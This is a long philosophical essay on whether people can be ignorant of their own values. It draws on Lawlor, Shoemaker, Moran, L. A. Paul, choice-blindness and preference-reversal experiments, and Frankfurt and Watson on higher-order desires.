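Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes a young woman called Katherine who is watching her son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She can't tell whether this is a wish, a question or an idle thought. Over the next weeks, she notices that she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn when she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, and that she feels something like envy when an acquaintance says she is pregnant. She tries saying "I think I want another" to see whether she resists it. Then she deliberately replays the scenes she keeps imagining, and notices that the child in them is always just like her son. Perhaps she wants her son's babyhood again more than she wants a second child.

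Lawlor calls this causal self-interpretation. Katherine asks what makes her keep thinking about babies, and infers whichever desire best explains those thoughts, her envy and her fears. She can be wrong, just as a doctor can be wrong when inferring an illness from several symptoms. Lawlor doesn't claim that people always find out what they want this way. Someone may realise that she wanted something only when news keenly disappoints her. Ana's relief might have taught her something in a similar way.

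Lawlor gives two signs that Katherine has found the right answer. The desire for another child explains the images and feelings she has been having, and those images and feelings change once she accepts it. She begins to feel hope or anticipation, and she asks how she and her family might manage another child instead of whether she wants one. But feeling at ease with an answer is weak evidence that it is true, because some people find it so uncomfortable not to know what they want that they seize on the first answer and live by it. Others live with an answer for a while to test it, as Katherine might by keeping the baby clothes a little longer.

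People also find it hard to keep saying "I don't know". If Katherine never reaches an answer, Lawlor expects her to feel pressure to settle on one that fits her inaction, such as "I wanted a child, but not enough". Her inaction would then be shaping her account of what she had wanted.

There is some evidence that people can become aware of hidden motives if they picture a coming event in detail and notice which feelings it would bring. In a review cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Wilson and Dunn draw this conclusion from an experiment by Schultheiss and Brunstein. Still, Katherine's inference assumes that her desires cause her images. Lawlor leaves open whether they do, and only speculates that because attention is limited, a desire that produces gripping images is more likely to be satisfied. If Katherine's images come from her mother's hints or a run of advertisements,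 the most natural explanation, that her desires caused them, will be false. She might find it convincing anyway, since experiments on choice blindness have shown that people can sincerely explain choices they never made.

### Could a rational person be blind to her own desires?

Sydney Shoemaker argued that one kind of self-ignorance, which he called self-blindness, is impossible. A self-blind person would be perfectly rational and would understand what beliefs and desires are, but she could learn about her own only as she learns about other people's, for instance by watching what she does. Shoemaker reasoned that if people knew their own minds through an inner sense, someone could lack that sense and still be perfectly rational, as a blind person can be. *Shoemaker on self-blindness* (Byrne and Paul, 2015) sets out his argument using an imaginary self-blind man called George.

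1. George is rational, so he can see that there is something wrong with saying "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining."
2. He therefore avoids saying such things.
3. He also sees that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe that it's raining?" as to "Is it raining?"
4. So nothing he says or does gives away that he lacks ordinary knowledge of his beliefs.
5. If George could be self-blind in spite of this, we couldn't be sure that everyone isn't. Shoemaker thinks it better to conclude that nobody can be self-blind about beliefs.

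Byrne and Paul find problems with the last two steps. Suppose George sees the cat come in soaking wet and hears a forecast of rain. He also notices that he is going out without an umbrella and carrying important papers that rain would spoil. His evidence suggests both that it is raining and that he doesn't believe it. Shoemaker replies that George must also take into account the fact that he has evidence of rain. But having that evidence involves believing that the cat is wet, and George is not supposed to know what he believes.

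Even if George behaved exactly like everyone else, he might have found a way to fake self-knowledge. And if he really had self-knowledge, other people might still have an inner sense and use reasoning as a backup. Similarly, people with red-green colour blindness use other cues so well that they usually don't realise they have it until they take a special test, but that doesn't show that nobody has normal colour vision.

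Shoemaker has another argument, covered in further course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015). Rational people revise their attitudes to make them consistent, and he says that to do this rationally, they must know what their attitudes are. One objection is that the revising could happen automatically. The reply in the notes is that some of the steps people take, such as running a further experiment to resolve a contradiction, make sense only if they know that their beliefs conflict. The same seems true of values. Ana can't deliberately balance manual work against evenings at home unless she knows that she cares about both. But she could know this and still overlook a third value, so the argument doesn't show that she knows all her values.

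The argument about George is harder to extend from beliefs to values. Its third step relies on a question about the weather having the same answer as a question about George's mind. For desires, Shoemaker suggests the question "Shall I give you X?", since a rational person who would say yes to it will also say yes to "Do you want X?" This works well for a cup of tea, but Lawlor imagines someone asking Katherine, "Shall I give you another child?" Katherine could be fully rational and understand every word without having an answer. She would have to imagine having the child and interpret how she felt, which is what she was doing already. Lawlor notes that Shoemaker himself, in an earlier paper, could find no general method for listing one's desires that was as simple as listing one's beliefs by saying what is true.

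Ana would have said yes at any time in those ten years if a hospital had offered her a surgeon's job. If wanting to be a surgeon is just being disposed to accept, then she wanted it, and Shoemaker is probably right that she would know. But wanting it may also involve being glad to get it and sorry to lose it, in which case her yes would not settle whether she wanted it. Shoemaker's argument is most convincing for wants that an offer can fully reveal. A person's deeper values also show in how she reacts to events that may not happen for years, and she can be rational without foreseeing those reactions.

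### Does reflection find a value or make one?

If Katherine ends up saying "I want another child", she may have discovered a desire or just acquired one. It is particularly hard to tell these apart using transparency. Nishi Shah and David Velleman pointed out that when someone considers whether there will be a third world war, she may form a new belief. She can't prevent this by resolving to draw no new conclusions, because she would have to know which ones she had already drawn. Byrne accepts that the diner in his example had no desire to go to the Indian restaurant until his friend asked. The diner still knows what he wants now. But if Ana asks herself today whether surgery is desirable, she won't learn from her answer whether she wanted to be a surgeon five years ago.

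Richard Moran thinks that when people ask themselves what they want, they are normally making up their minds. A woman who asks herself whether she is afraid of being unemployed considers whether unemployment is something to fear, and if she decides it is, she is afraid of it. He treats desires the same way. Suppose instead that a therapist persuades a man that he wants revenge. The man may be right to believe it, but if he sees no reason to take revenge, he can't endorse the desire. Moran would call him estranged from it, and doesn't count what he has learned as ordinary self-knowledge. On this view, someone who doesn't know what she wants normally hasn't made up her mind yet.

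Lawlor objects that Moran has replaced the question of what a person wants with the question of what to want. Katherine might want another child but decide against it because the family can't afford one. Or she might work hard for a promotion because everyone says she should, then realise she doesn't want it. In both cases, she can answer either question correctly without knowing the answer to the other. Lawlor is right that the questions are different. But a value also has to guide a person's choices, so Moran's view explains part of what it takes to have one. The man found his desire for revenge without creating it, but it won't be one of his values unless he lets it guide him.

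Charles Taylor's position lies between discovery and decision. He holds that people interpret themselves, and that their interpretations help shape what they feel. A woman who is ashamed wants to hide, but she can't say what this feeling is about without ideas such as dignity and respect. As she understands her shame better, the shame changes. Lawlor takes Taylor to hold the same view of desires, because Taylor links them so closely to emotions. Taylor thinks a new description changes what a person feels only if she comes to see and feel that it is right, so people can't give themselves new feelings just by renaming the old ones.

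This leaves some room for error. Before Katherine decides what she wants, she already has her memories of a newborn, her envy and her images of a child like her son, so she would be wrong to say that babies don't interest her. But these feelings fit both a desire for a second child and a desire to have her son's babyhood back, and there may be no fact yet about which of the two she has. If she tells herself that she wants a second child and starts making plans, her vague longing becomes a longing for a second child, and what she says about herself becomes true.

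We can sometimes tell whether this has happened by looking at when the evidence appeared. If Katherine already wanted a second child last spring, the desire should help explain what she felt then, including her envy. If she felt nothing relevant until she announced her decision, the decision probably produced the desire. This test works only if she remembers last spring accurately. People may remember the past in a way that fits what they have since concluded about themselves, so a diary from that time would be better evidence than her memory.

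Each of these accounts may be right about some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that some philosophers now defend pluralism, the view that people have several ways of knowing their own minds. Someone choosing a restaurant can learn what he wants by making up his mind, while Katherine may need to investigate.

### Experiences that change a person's preferences

Katherine has already had one baby, so she has some idea of what a second would be like. Before her first, she had no such experience to go on, a problem the philosopher L. A. Paul described in 2014. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* illustrates part of the problem with durian, a pungent fruit. When you first taste it, you learn what it is like and how much you value it. Having a child teaches people something similar, but it also changes what they care about. Paul calls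 experiences that do both transformative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already argued that big decisions are not subject to rationality, because they tend to transform the person who makes them.

Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, distinguish two problems. First, if someone's evaluation of an outcome depends partly on what it will be like for her, she can't predict its value on good evidence before she has experienced it. Second, if she foresees that her preferences will change, it is unclear whether she should decide by her present preferences alone. Self-knowledge doesn't solve either problem. A woman deciding whether to have a child may know exactly what she wants today, but she won't judge her life as a mother by today's preferences.

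The main reply, which Richard Pettigrew has developed in most detail, is that she can treat her future preferences as another uncertainty. Even without knowing what parenthood will be like, she can use other parents' reports to assign probabilities to how much she will value it. Similarly, a man who has never broken his leg can sensibly avoid breaking it because people who have broken theirs nearly always describe it as a bad experience. The prospective parent can then make the same calculation as Ana, who gave each of her two possible utility functions a probability.

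This is a good answer to ignorance about the future, but it does less to show whose preferences should count. Suppose that Dora, who has no children, gives a childless life a utility of 6 and parenthood a utility of 2. If she has a child, she will come to give parenthood a utility of 9. If she doesn't, her preferences will stay the same. By her present preferences, she should remain childless. But she will later approve of whichever choice she makes, so she can't use that approval to decide between them.

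Pettigrew proposes averaging the utilities of a person's earlier, present and later selves. If Dora gives weight *w* to the self she would become and the rest to her present self, parenthood is worth

(1 − *w*) × 2 + *w* × 9 = 2 + 7*w*.

Both selves value a childless life at 6, so it is worth 6 whatever the weight. She should therefore have a child only if *w* is more than 4/7. Her preferences don't determine what *w* should be. The problem of units comes back too, because her two selves may not measure utility on the same scale. If we double both of the later self's numbers, to 12 for a childless life and 18 for parenthood, parenthood is the better choice when *w* is more than 2/5.

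L. A. Paul suggests that Dora could choose by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become. But choosing this way wouldn't tell Dora what she had wanted all along. If she has a child and later says she had always wanted one, she will be wrong, because in this example she preferred not to have one.

### Acting for a value that one does not yet hold

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people usually acquire a new value gradually, by working at it. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class who doesn't yet love classical music. The student keeps drifting off during a symphony, so she promises herself chocolate if she listens properly. The chocolate helps her concentrate, but it isn't why she took the class. If she got a good mark without coming to love the music, she would feel she had failed. She believes there is something in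 the music that she can't yet hear. Callard calls her reason for listening proleptic, because it anticipates a value she will fully grasp only if she succeeds.

The student knows that she doesn't love the music yet, so she is not ignorant of her actual values. She can't make herself love it just by deciding to. If she does come to love it, she won't have discovered that she loved it all along.

The student's ordinary desires explain well why she starts the course, but they explain less convincingly what she does midway through. Callard can point out that a student who wanted only to impress her friends would be content to seem to love music. But the student may instead want to enjoy whatever is worth enjoying, and trust friends who say that symphonies are. That desire would also leave her dissatisfied if she got only a good mark. By the middle of the course, however, she has begun to hear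 something in the slow movements and listens partly for that. She now partly grasps the value, although less than she hopes to.

Ana may have been like this student. When she said "I want to be a surgeon" at twenty, she could have meant that she was trying to become someone who loved surgery. If so, she was telling the truth, and her relief ten years later would mean that the attempt had failed.

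### Progress and mere change

Most people think that some changes in their values are improvements, such as learning to love music, and that others are not, such as taking up a cruel hobby to please friends. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems and institutions to be able to tell the difference. They object that models based on preferences record only that a ranking has changed, so a person who has reconsidered what matters to her looks the same as one who has been manipulated. They propose several tests of whether a change is an improvement, drawn mostly from philosophers.

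One test, which comes from Taylor, is whether the new value repairs an error or omission in the old one. In his example, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her, and he vaguely supposes that nobody can love and resent the same person. When he realises that people can, he becomes sure that he loves her. His new view is better because he reached it by clearing up a confusion. The test needs no final theory of love. But it assumes that the old view contained a mistake, and Dora's preference for a childless life may not have. It also assumes that we can recognise a mistake, but a cult's recruits may be as sure as Joe that they have cleared up a confusion.

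Another test, based on work by Ruth Chang, applies when two values conflict. A woman who cares about both honesty and tact may come to care about respecting the person she is talking to, which explains when she should be blunt and when she should be gentle. Edelman and colleagues count this as an improvement because the new value is more comprehensive. This assumes that both old values deserved a place and that the new one determines when each should give way. "A good life" covers Ana's manual work and her evenings at home, but it doesn't determine how much of each she should have.

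Velleman suggests that values are considerations that remain good across different people, situations and times. Honesty meets this standard, unlike a passing fashion. Edelman and colleagues offer it as a test of what counts as a value. The test works only if anything worth valuing is good from many standpoints, so it is a poor test for personal commitments. Katherine's wish for another child would be no less important if none of her neighbours shared it.

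People can also judge whether a change in someone else's values is wise. Edelman and colleagues describe a method by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman in which a language model interviews people about questions such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they focused on other things, such as whether she had a chance to talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether moving from one value to another in that situation would make someone wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" that shows which values people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

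Fairness is different from wisdom, though, and the method assumes that people can recognise wisdom in others and that the interviews bring out what participants already cared about. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that in long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to separate what users would say unprompted from suggestions they merely accept. An interview by a language model could have the same problem.

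A final test is whether the person would endorse the change on reflection. Edelman and colleagues rely on this when they contrast reconsidering one's values with drifting under outside pressure. But if the change has also altered how she reflects, she may endorse it only because it has happened. Dora would approve of motherhood only after having a child. The test requires a point of view that the change hasn't affected, and some philosophers try to supply one by imagining her fully informed. We could instead look for a single set of values that most simply explains her feelings before and after the change, but that assumes her feelings are evidence of her values.

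Most of these tests assess whether the new values are better, so they are evidence about correct values more than actual ones. Suppose Ana takes up teaching because she realises she had never considered what her children needed from her. Her change of career would correct an omission, and her friends might all agree that she had become wiser. Even so, she may not have wanted to teach when she was twenty.

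## Do experiments find hidden preferences or preferences made on the spot?

Nobody can go back and check what Ana wanted when she was twenty, but psychologists can study similar mistakes on a smaller scale. They record what a person chooses, secretly change something, and compare what the person says afterwards with the record.

### Wrong about the reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave a pair's position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. In a similar survey with four different nightgowns, 378 people also favoured the right-hand end.

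In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson expected this pair to make students more likely to say "Tide". Across the eight such cues they used, the frequency of the target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers with reasons such as Tide being the best-known detergent or the one their mothers used. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people guess at the causes of their judgements instead of observing them. The guesses come from common-sense theories about what usually makes someone like or choose a thing, and they are right when the theory happens to fit.

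These are mistakes about reasons. A student may be wrong about why she said "Tide" and still know that she likes it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that people who cite the stocking study against introspection have not identified what introspection is meant to reveal. The study is also a poor test for hidden preferences because the pairs of stockings were identical, so the shoppers almost certainly had no favourite until the interviewer asked for one.

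The studies can't show how often people misjudge their reasons in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Critics who reanalysed a later study by Nisbett and Bellows found that its participants had some insight into what had influenced them.

One experiment in Nisbett and Wilson's review is closer to Ana's case. Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had a free choice moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. If Ana came to dislike surgery only in her last year of training, she might sincerely remember never having wanted it.

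### Choice blindness

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a cue had influenced a group, but not that any particular student had named Tide because of it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

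People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when suspicions they mentioned afterwards are included. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others praised a smile while looking at a solemn face, so they were apparently still describing their original choice. Independent raters judged the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

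Choice blindness also occurs with tastes and smells. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that shoppers who sampled jams and teas detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half the time.

People may not care much which of two jams they prefer, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 9. When a participant turned back a page to discuss her answers, a hidden slip of paper came away and reversed the meaning of two statements. If she had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor everyone's e-mail to fight terrorism, her rating now meant that she agreed they should be permitted to do so.

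People accepted slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one of their two. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of most of the explanations. They unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with extreme opinions were more likely to notice a reversal, but they still missed 31% of reversals of answers at the very end of the scale. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, a separate experiment with a questionnaire, participants corrected more of the changes (61% of 161), though 72% of participants missed at least one.

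Hall and colleagues ask how a person's attitude can be real if they will defend the opposite a moment later. They are reluctant to conclude that half of all Swedes have no opinions about the most prominent current moral issues. They also hesitate to blame the questionnaire, since people defended the reversed answers convincingly and most opinion research relies on similar scales. But a participant might care about both privacy and safety from terrorism without having settled which matters more, and so could argue sincerely for either policy. Like Ana, who cares about both manual work and evenings at home, she would have real values. She would only lack a fixed ranking of privacy and safety.

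### Do people notice and say nothing?

All these results depend on people saying something when they notice a swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested whether they do. Its 41 participants looked at pairs of photographs on a screen and picked the one they thought other people had rated more beautiful. On eight trials, the computer then displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds before the participant had to explain her choice.

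Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the experimenters told them about the manipulation, they identified 84%, including most of those they had not reported. They averaged less than one false identification each. The ten people who had reported no swaps later identified nearly seven of the eight on average. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight admitted inventing reasons for them. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also grew larger after unreported swaps than after ordinary trials. A second experiment, with 23 people and photographs of faces, again found that people often noticed swaps without reporting them.

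This is strong evidence that experimenters have counted some people as blind to a swap when they had noticed it but were too polite or puzzled to say so. But eight swaps are easier to notice than two or three, and people who have just learned of a trick may convince themselves that they had seen through it. Unreported detection also seems to explain little of the moral survey's result. When Hall and colleagues showed participants how the slip of paper worked and asked whether they had felt that anything was wrong, participants reported noticing only about another 4% of the reversals.

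Trust in the experimenter seems to matter too. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. When the experimenter seemed competent, they may have noticed just as many swaps and kept quiet, or they may have doubted their own memory rather than the experimenter. Either way, a participant's failure to object doesn't show that she had no preference.

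In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people can also make the opposite mistake, confidently rejecting the face they had wanted if they seemed to have reached it through the wrong movement. The participants apparently judged whether an outcome was theirs more by remembering what they had done than by considering afresh what they liked. That would also help explain why so many people accept a swapped face from a skilful conjuror.

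### When a false answer becomes true

People who believe a false report of their own opinion may later adopt the reported opinion. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people to mark on a tablet how far they agreed with twelve political statements, such as a proposal to put Swedish schools back under national control. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, after secretly moving two of them to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer, and they corrected 48% of the altered ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 232 new people, participants corrected 50%.

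A week later, before learning of the trick, participants answered the same questions again. Of the altered answers they had accepted, 41% in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer. Of the unaltered answers, only 12% and 17% had switched sides.

Those figures exaggerate the trick's effect. The people who accepted an altered answer had been less confident of the original, so they might have been more likely to change their minds anyway. Because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter, it is fairer to compare all altered answers, including those that participants corrected, with all unaltered ones. By that measure, the trick shifted opinions by 12 or 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. False feedback can therefore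 have a lasting effect, though a modest one on average.

The experimenters also asked half of the participants to explain their answers. Among people who accepted an altered answer, giving reasons for it increased the immediate shift by about 10 points, so they seem to have persuaded themselves, though talking for longer made no difference. The effect may not last when people choose between faces rather than answer political questions. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people came to prefer the swapped face in the short term, but Strandberg and colleagues report that the effect had gone a week later.

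Suppose a woman opposes national control of schools, and the tablet misleads her into saying she supports it. If her opposition was settled, her statement is false when she makes it, but it becomes true if she then argues herself into supporting national control. Katherine could similarly come to want a second child by telling herself that she wants one. But most people's unaltered answers stayed on the same side of the scale for a week, so these people were not making up their politics each time someone asked.

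### Prices from a random number

Economists often infer preferences from what people will pay. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of several products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. A student whose number ended in 34, for example, was asked about paying $34 for a cordless keyboard. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy the product. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered about $56 for the keyboard on average, compared with about $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

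Yet more than 95% of the students would pay more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. An irrelevant number influences a person's first valuation, and the person then values other things consistently with it. An economist who saw only that the students offered more for better products might conclude that they already knew what each was worth to them.

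In a further experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked some people whether they would listen to an unpleasant noise for 10 cents and others whether they would do it for 50 cents, then asked everyone how much they would need for different lengths of it. People who had heard the higher figure asked for about 50% more, but both groups wanted more money for longer noises. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated this experiment and found a much weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. The original effects therefore look too large to take as typical. Random numbers probably do influence some prices, especially when people have little idea what something usually costs.

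Even if the keyboard result were entirely reliable, the students would have known something about their preferences, since they ranked the keyboard above the trackball whatever their number. But they seem to have had no settled view of how much money the keyboard was worth to them. A person can know which of two things she prefers even if there is no fact about how strongly she prefers it.

### Constructed or discovered?

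The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people often construct a preference when they need one, and that the way they construct it depends on the question. In experiments published in 1971, they offered people pairs of bets such as these:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
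| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they chose the safe bet. If they preferred the safe bet, they should have priced it higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people set a price by starting from the size of the prize and adjusting too little for the odds, but give the odds more weight when they choose between bets. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted the result, but they found the same reversals when they repeated the experiment in 1979 with controls for the explanations an economist might offer.

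Plott later proposed that people make these mistakes because they are inexperienced. According to his discovered preference hypothesis (1996), people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to think carefully before they can act on them. On this view, people choose impulsively at first, and their choices come to reflect their preferences as they gain experience.

Experience makes some choices more consistent. List (2003) gave people at a sports card fair one of two souvenirs at random and let them swap it for the other. If owning a souvenir made no difference to how much people liked it, about half should have swapped. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, compared with 23% of ordinary visitors. People who trade easily may be more likely to become dealers, but List also found that ordinary collectors became more willing to swap as they gained trading experience.

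The dealers may have learned what they really wanted, as Plott would say, but they may also have learned a habit of treating souvenirs as stock. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, found that when people took part in a series of auctions, their bids moved towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. The bids became more regular partly because people had learned from the market what to bid, so a preference that becomes stable with practice need not have existed beforehand.

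*Preference Discovery* (2020), by Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, avoids this difficulty by assigning values to fictitious goods. Participants could learn what each good was worth to them only by trying it, and trying everything was costly, so some values remained undiscovered. The participants were ignorant of values that were already fixed, but the experimenters had fixed them, as Clippy's programmers fixed its goal. The experiment shows how people might fail to discover a taste if they have one, but it can't show that Ana already had a taste for teaching.

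Both accounts can be right about different preferences. Someone who has never tasted durian probably has a nose and palate that already determine whether she will like it, so she discovers her preference by tasting it. But there may be nothing comparable that determines how many dollars she would pay for a keyboard.

### The preference underneath the mistakes

If an irrelevant number can change what people want to buy, it is unclear which of their choices a government should respect. Many behavioural welfare economists try to identify people's errors, correct for them and recover the preferences underneath. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, describe the goal as finding what people would choose if they had complete information, unlimited mental ability and no lack of willpower. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed estimating how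 far a patient overweights losses and small probabilities when she considers gambles about her health, removing those distortions, and using the utility function that remains to choose her treatment.

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology. They see no evidence that such an agent exists. Consider a man who takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front, and fruit when it puts fruit there. Even if he knew everything about nutrition, reasoned perfectly and had complete self-control, he might still want whichever dessert he saw first. He would not have reasoned badly, so correcting his reasoning would not reveal which dessert he truly prefers.

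The objection is much weaker when a choice rests on a factual mistake. If the worker who puts her savings into her employer's shares has misjudged the risk, an economist can correct her and then ask what she wants, without assuming there is a second, wiser worker inside her.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2016) replied to Infante and colleagues along these lines. He treats people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them, and thinks economists can recognise circumstances that make the evidence unreliable without believing in an inner agent. This is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it shifts the question from what someone wants to what is good for her. That is a question about her correct values, and the economist could answer it even if there were no fact about which dessert she wanted.

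Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) propose a different approach, which assumes no hidden preference. On their main criterion, one option is better for a person than another if, in all the situations that count, she never chooses the second when the first is available. Bernheim has since argued for excluding choices in which the person misunderstood her options. The criterion cannot rank cake and fruit for the man in the cafeteria, who sometimes takes cake when fruit is available and sometimes the reverse. It therefore gives economists no advice in the cases where choices are least consistent.

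### Was the value there before anyone asked?

To show that someone is ignorant of a value, an experimenter needs evidence of that value other than the person's own reports. Some older studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review had such evidence. Zimbardo and colleagues asked people to take a second series of electric shocks. Those given only a trivial reason had weaker physical reactions and learned faster than those given a good one, as if the shocks hurt them less. But they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful. In an experiment by Valins and Ray, people who feared snakes looked at pictures of snakes while hearing what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but they reported no less fear.

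In most of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people's behaviour changed without any significant change in what they reported. If these results are reliable, people can be mistaken about their own fear or pain, and perhaps about how much they want something. But a rating scale may be too crude to register a small change, and Kent, Wilson and Nelson did not get the same result when they repeated the snake experiment in 1972. A fear of snakes is also simpler than a wish to be a surgeon, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

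There is no comparable evidence that the stocking shoppers had a favourite pair, or that the business students had a dollar value for the keyboard, before they were asked. The simpler explanation is that they had no settled preference to know. The moral survey probably included both kinds of people. Those who corrected a reversal showed that they had a view and knew it. Those who argued fluently for either side may have known each of their values without having settled which mattered more.

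Ana's relief could have begun on the afternoon she failed. But if her hospital's records show that she had been trading operations for ward rounds ever since she qualified to assist, she may have had a preference for years without noticing it.

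## When motives conflict, which of them is the agent's true value?

Now suppose Ana did notice that she kept trading away operations. She disliked this in herself and wished she looked forward to operating as her colleagues did. She also believed that a surgeon's life was the best one open to her. She knew about all these motives, but she could still have been wrong about which of them showed what she valued.

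Philosophers often illustrate such conflicts with an addict. Leo takes heroin every day. He craves it, thinks it is ruining his life, and wishes the craving would go away. Most people would say that he doesn't value heroin, even though he wants it more strongly than anything else. Philosophers explain this in different ways, which don't all lead to the same conclusion about Ana.

### Wanting to want something

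Harry Frankfurt's 1971 explanation is that people have desires about their own desires. Leo has a first-order desire to take heroin and another to stay off it. He also has second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack particular first-order ones. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a person's will is the desire that succeeds in making her act, and a second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be her will. Frankfurt needed the narrower idea of a second-order volition because of cases like a doctor who wants to crave heroin so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

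Leo wants his desire to stay off heroin to win. Frankfurt calls someone like him an unwilling addict, and says he can meaningfully claim that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. A willing addict has the same craving but is glad of it. Someone who doesn't care which of his desires wins is a "wanton". On this view, the strength of a desire doesn't determine whether a person identifies with it. Ana wants her desire to operate to win, so she identifies with that desire, and her reluctance is like Leo's craving.

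David Lewis (1989) turned a similar idea into a definition, on which to value something is to desire to desire it. He then used this definition in a theory about what people would value if they could imagine it fully. Leo desires his high but doesn't desire to desire it. He may feel no desire for an ordinary sober day, but he wishes he did, so he values the sober day. Ana would value surgery even if she lost all desire to operate, as long as she wanted the desire back. The doctor is a problem for the simplest version of this definition, because he desires to desire heroin but clearly doesn't value it. A defender of Lewis could count only the desires that people want to have for their own sake, since the doctor wants the craving as a means to understanding.

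On either account, Leo could be ignorant of what he values, because he can be as wrong about a second-order desire as about any other. He might tell his family for years that he wants to be rid of the craving, then find excuses to refuse a safe treatment that would remove it. Ana might say she wishes she loved operating when she is only repeating what trainees are supposed to say.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are simply more desires. If Leo's craving doesn't reflect his true values unless he approves of it, then his wish to lose the craving should need approval too. That would take a third-order desire, which would need a fourth-order one, and so on. If the wish needs no approval, it is unclear why the craving does.

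In 1971, Frankfurt suggested that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. Watson thought that stopping there was arbitrary. In 1987, Frankfurt answered by comparing the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column twice isn't being arbitrary if she stops because she is confident that further checks would give the same result. But a sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it. Leo's commitment has nothing similar to be right about, unless the commitment itself makes one desire his own. In that case, he is making up his mind, as Moran thinks people normally do when they ask themselves what they want.

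In the 1990s, Frankfurt added that to identify with a desire, a person only has to be satisfied with it, meaning they have no urge to change it. This stops the regress without adding another attitude. But in her last year of training, Ana might have no urge to change anything because she is too tired to think about it.

### Judging and caring

Watson's own view is that a person's values are the things she would say make for a good and defensible life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. He imagines a squash player who is losing badly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees nothing good in doing this, so he doesn't value it, however strong the urge is. On this view, Leo values being free of heroin because he thinks it is ruining his life, and Ana values surgery because she thinks a surgeon's life is the best one open to her.

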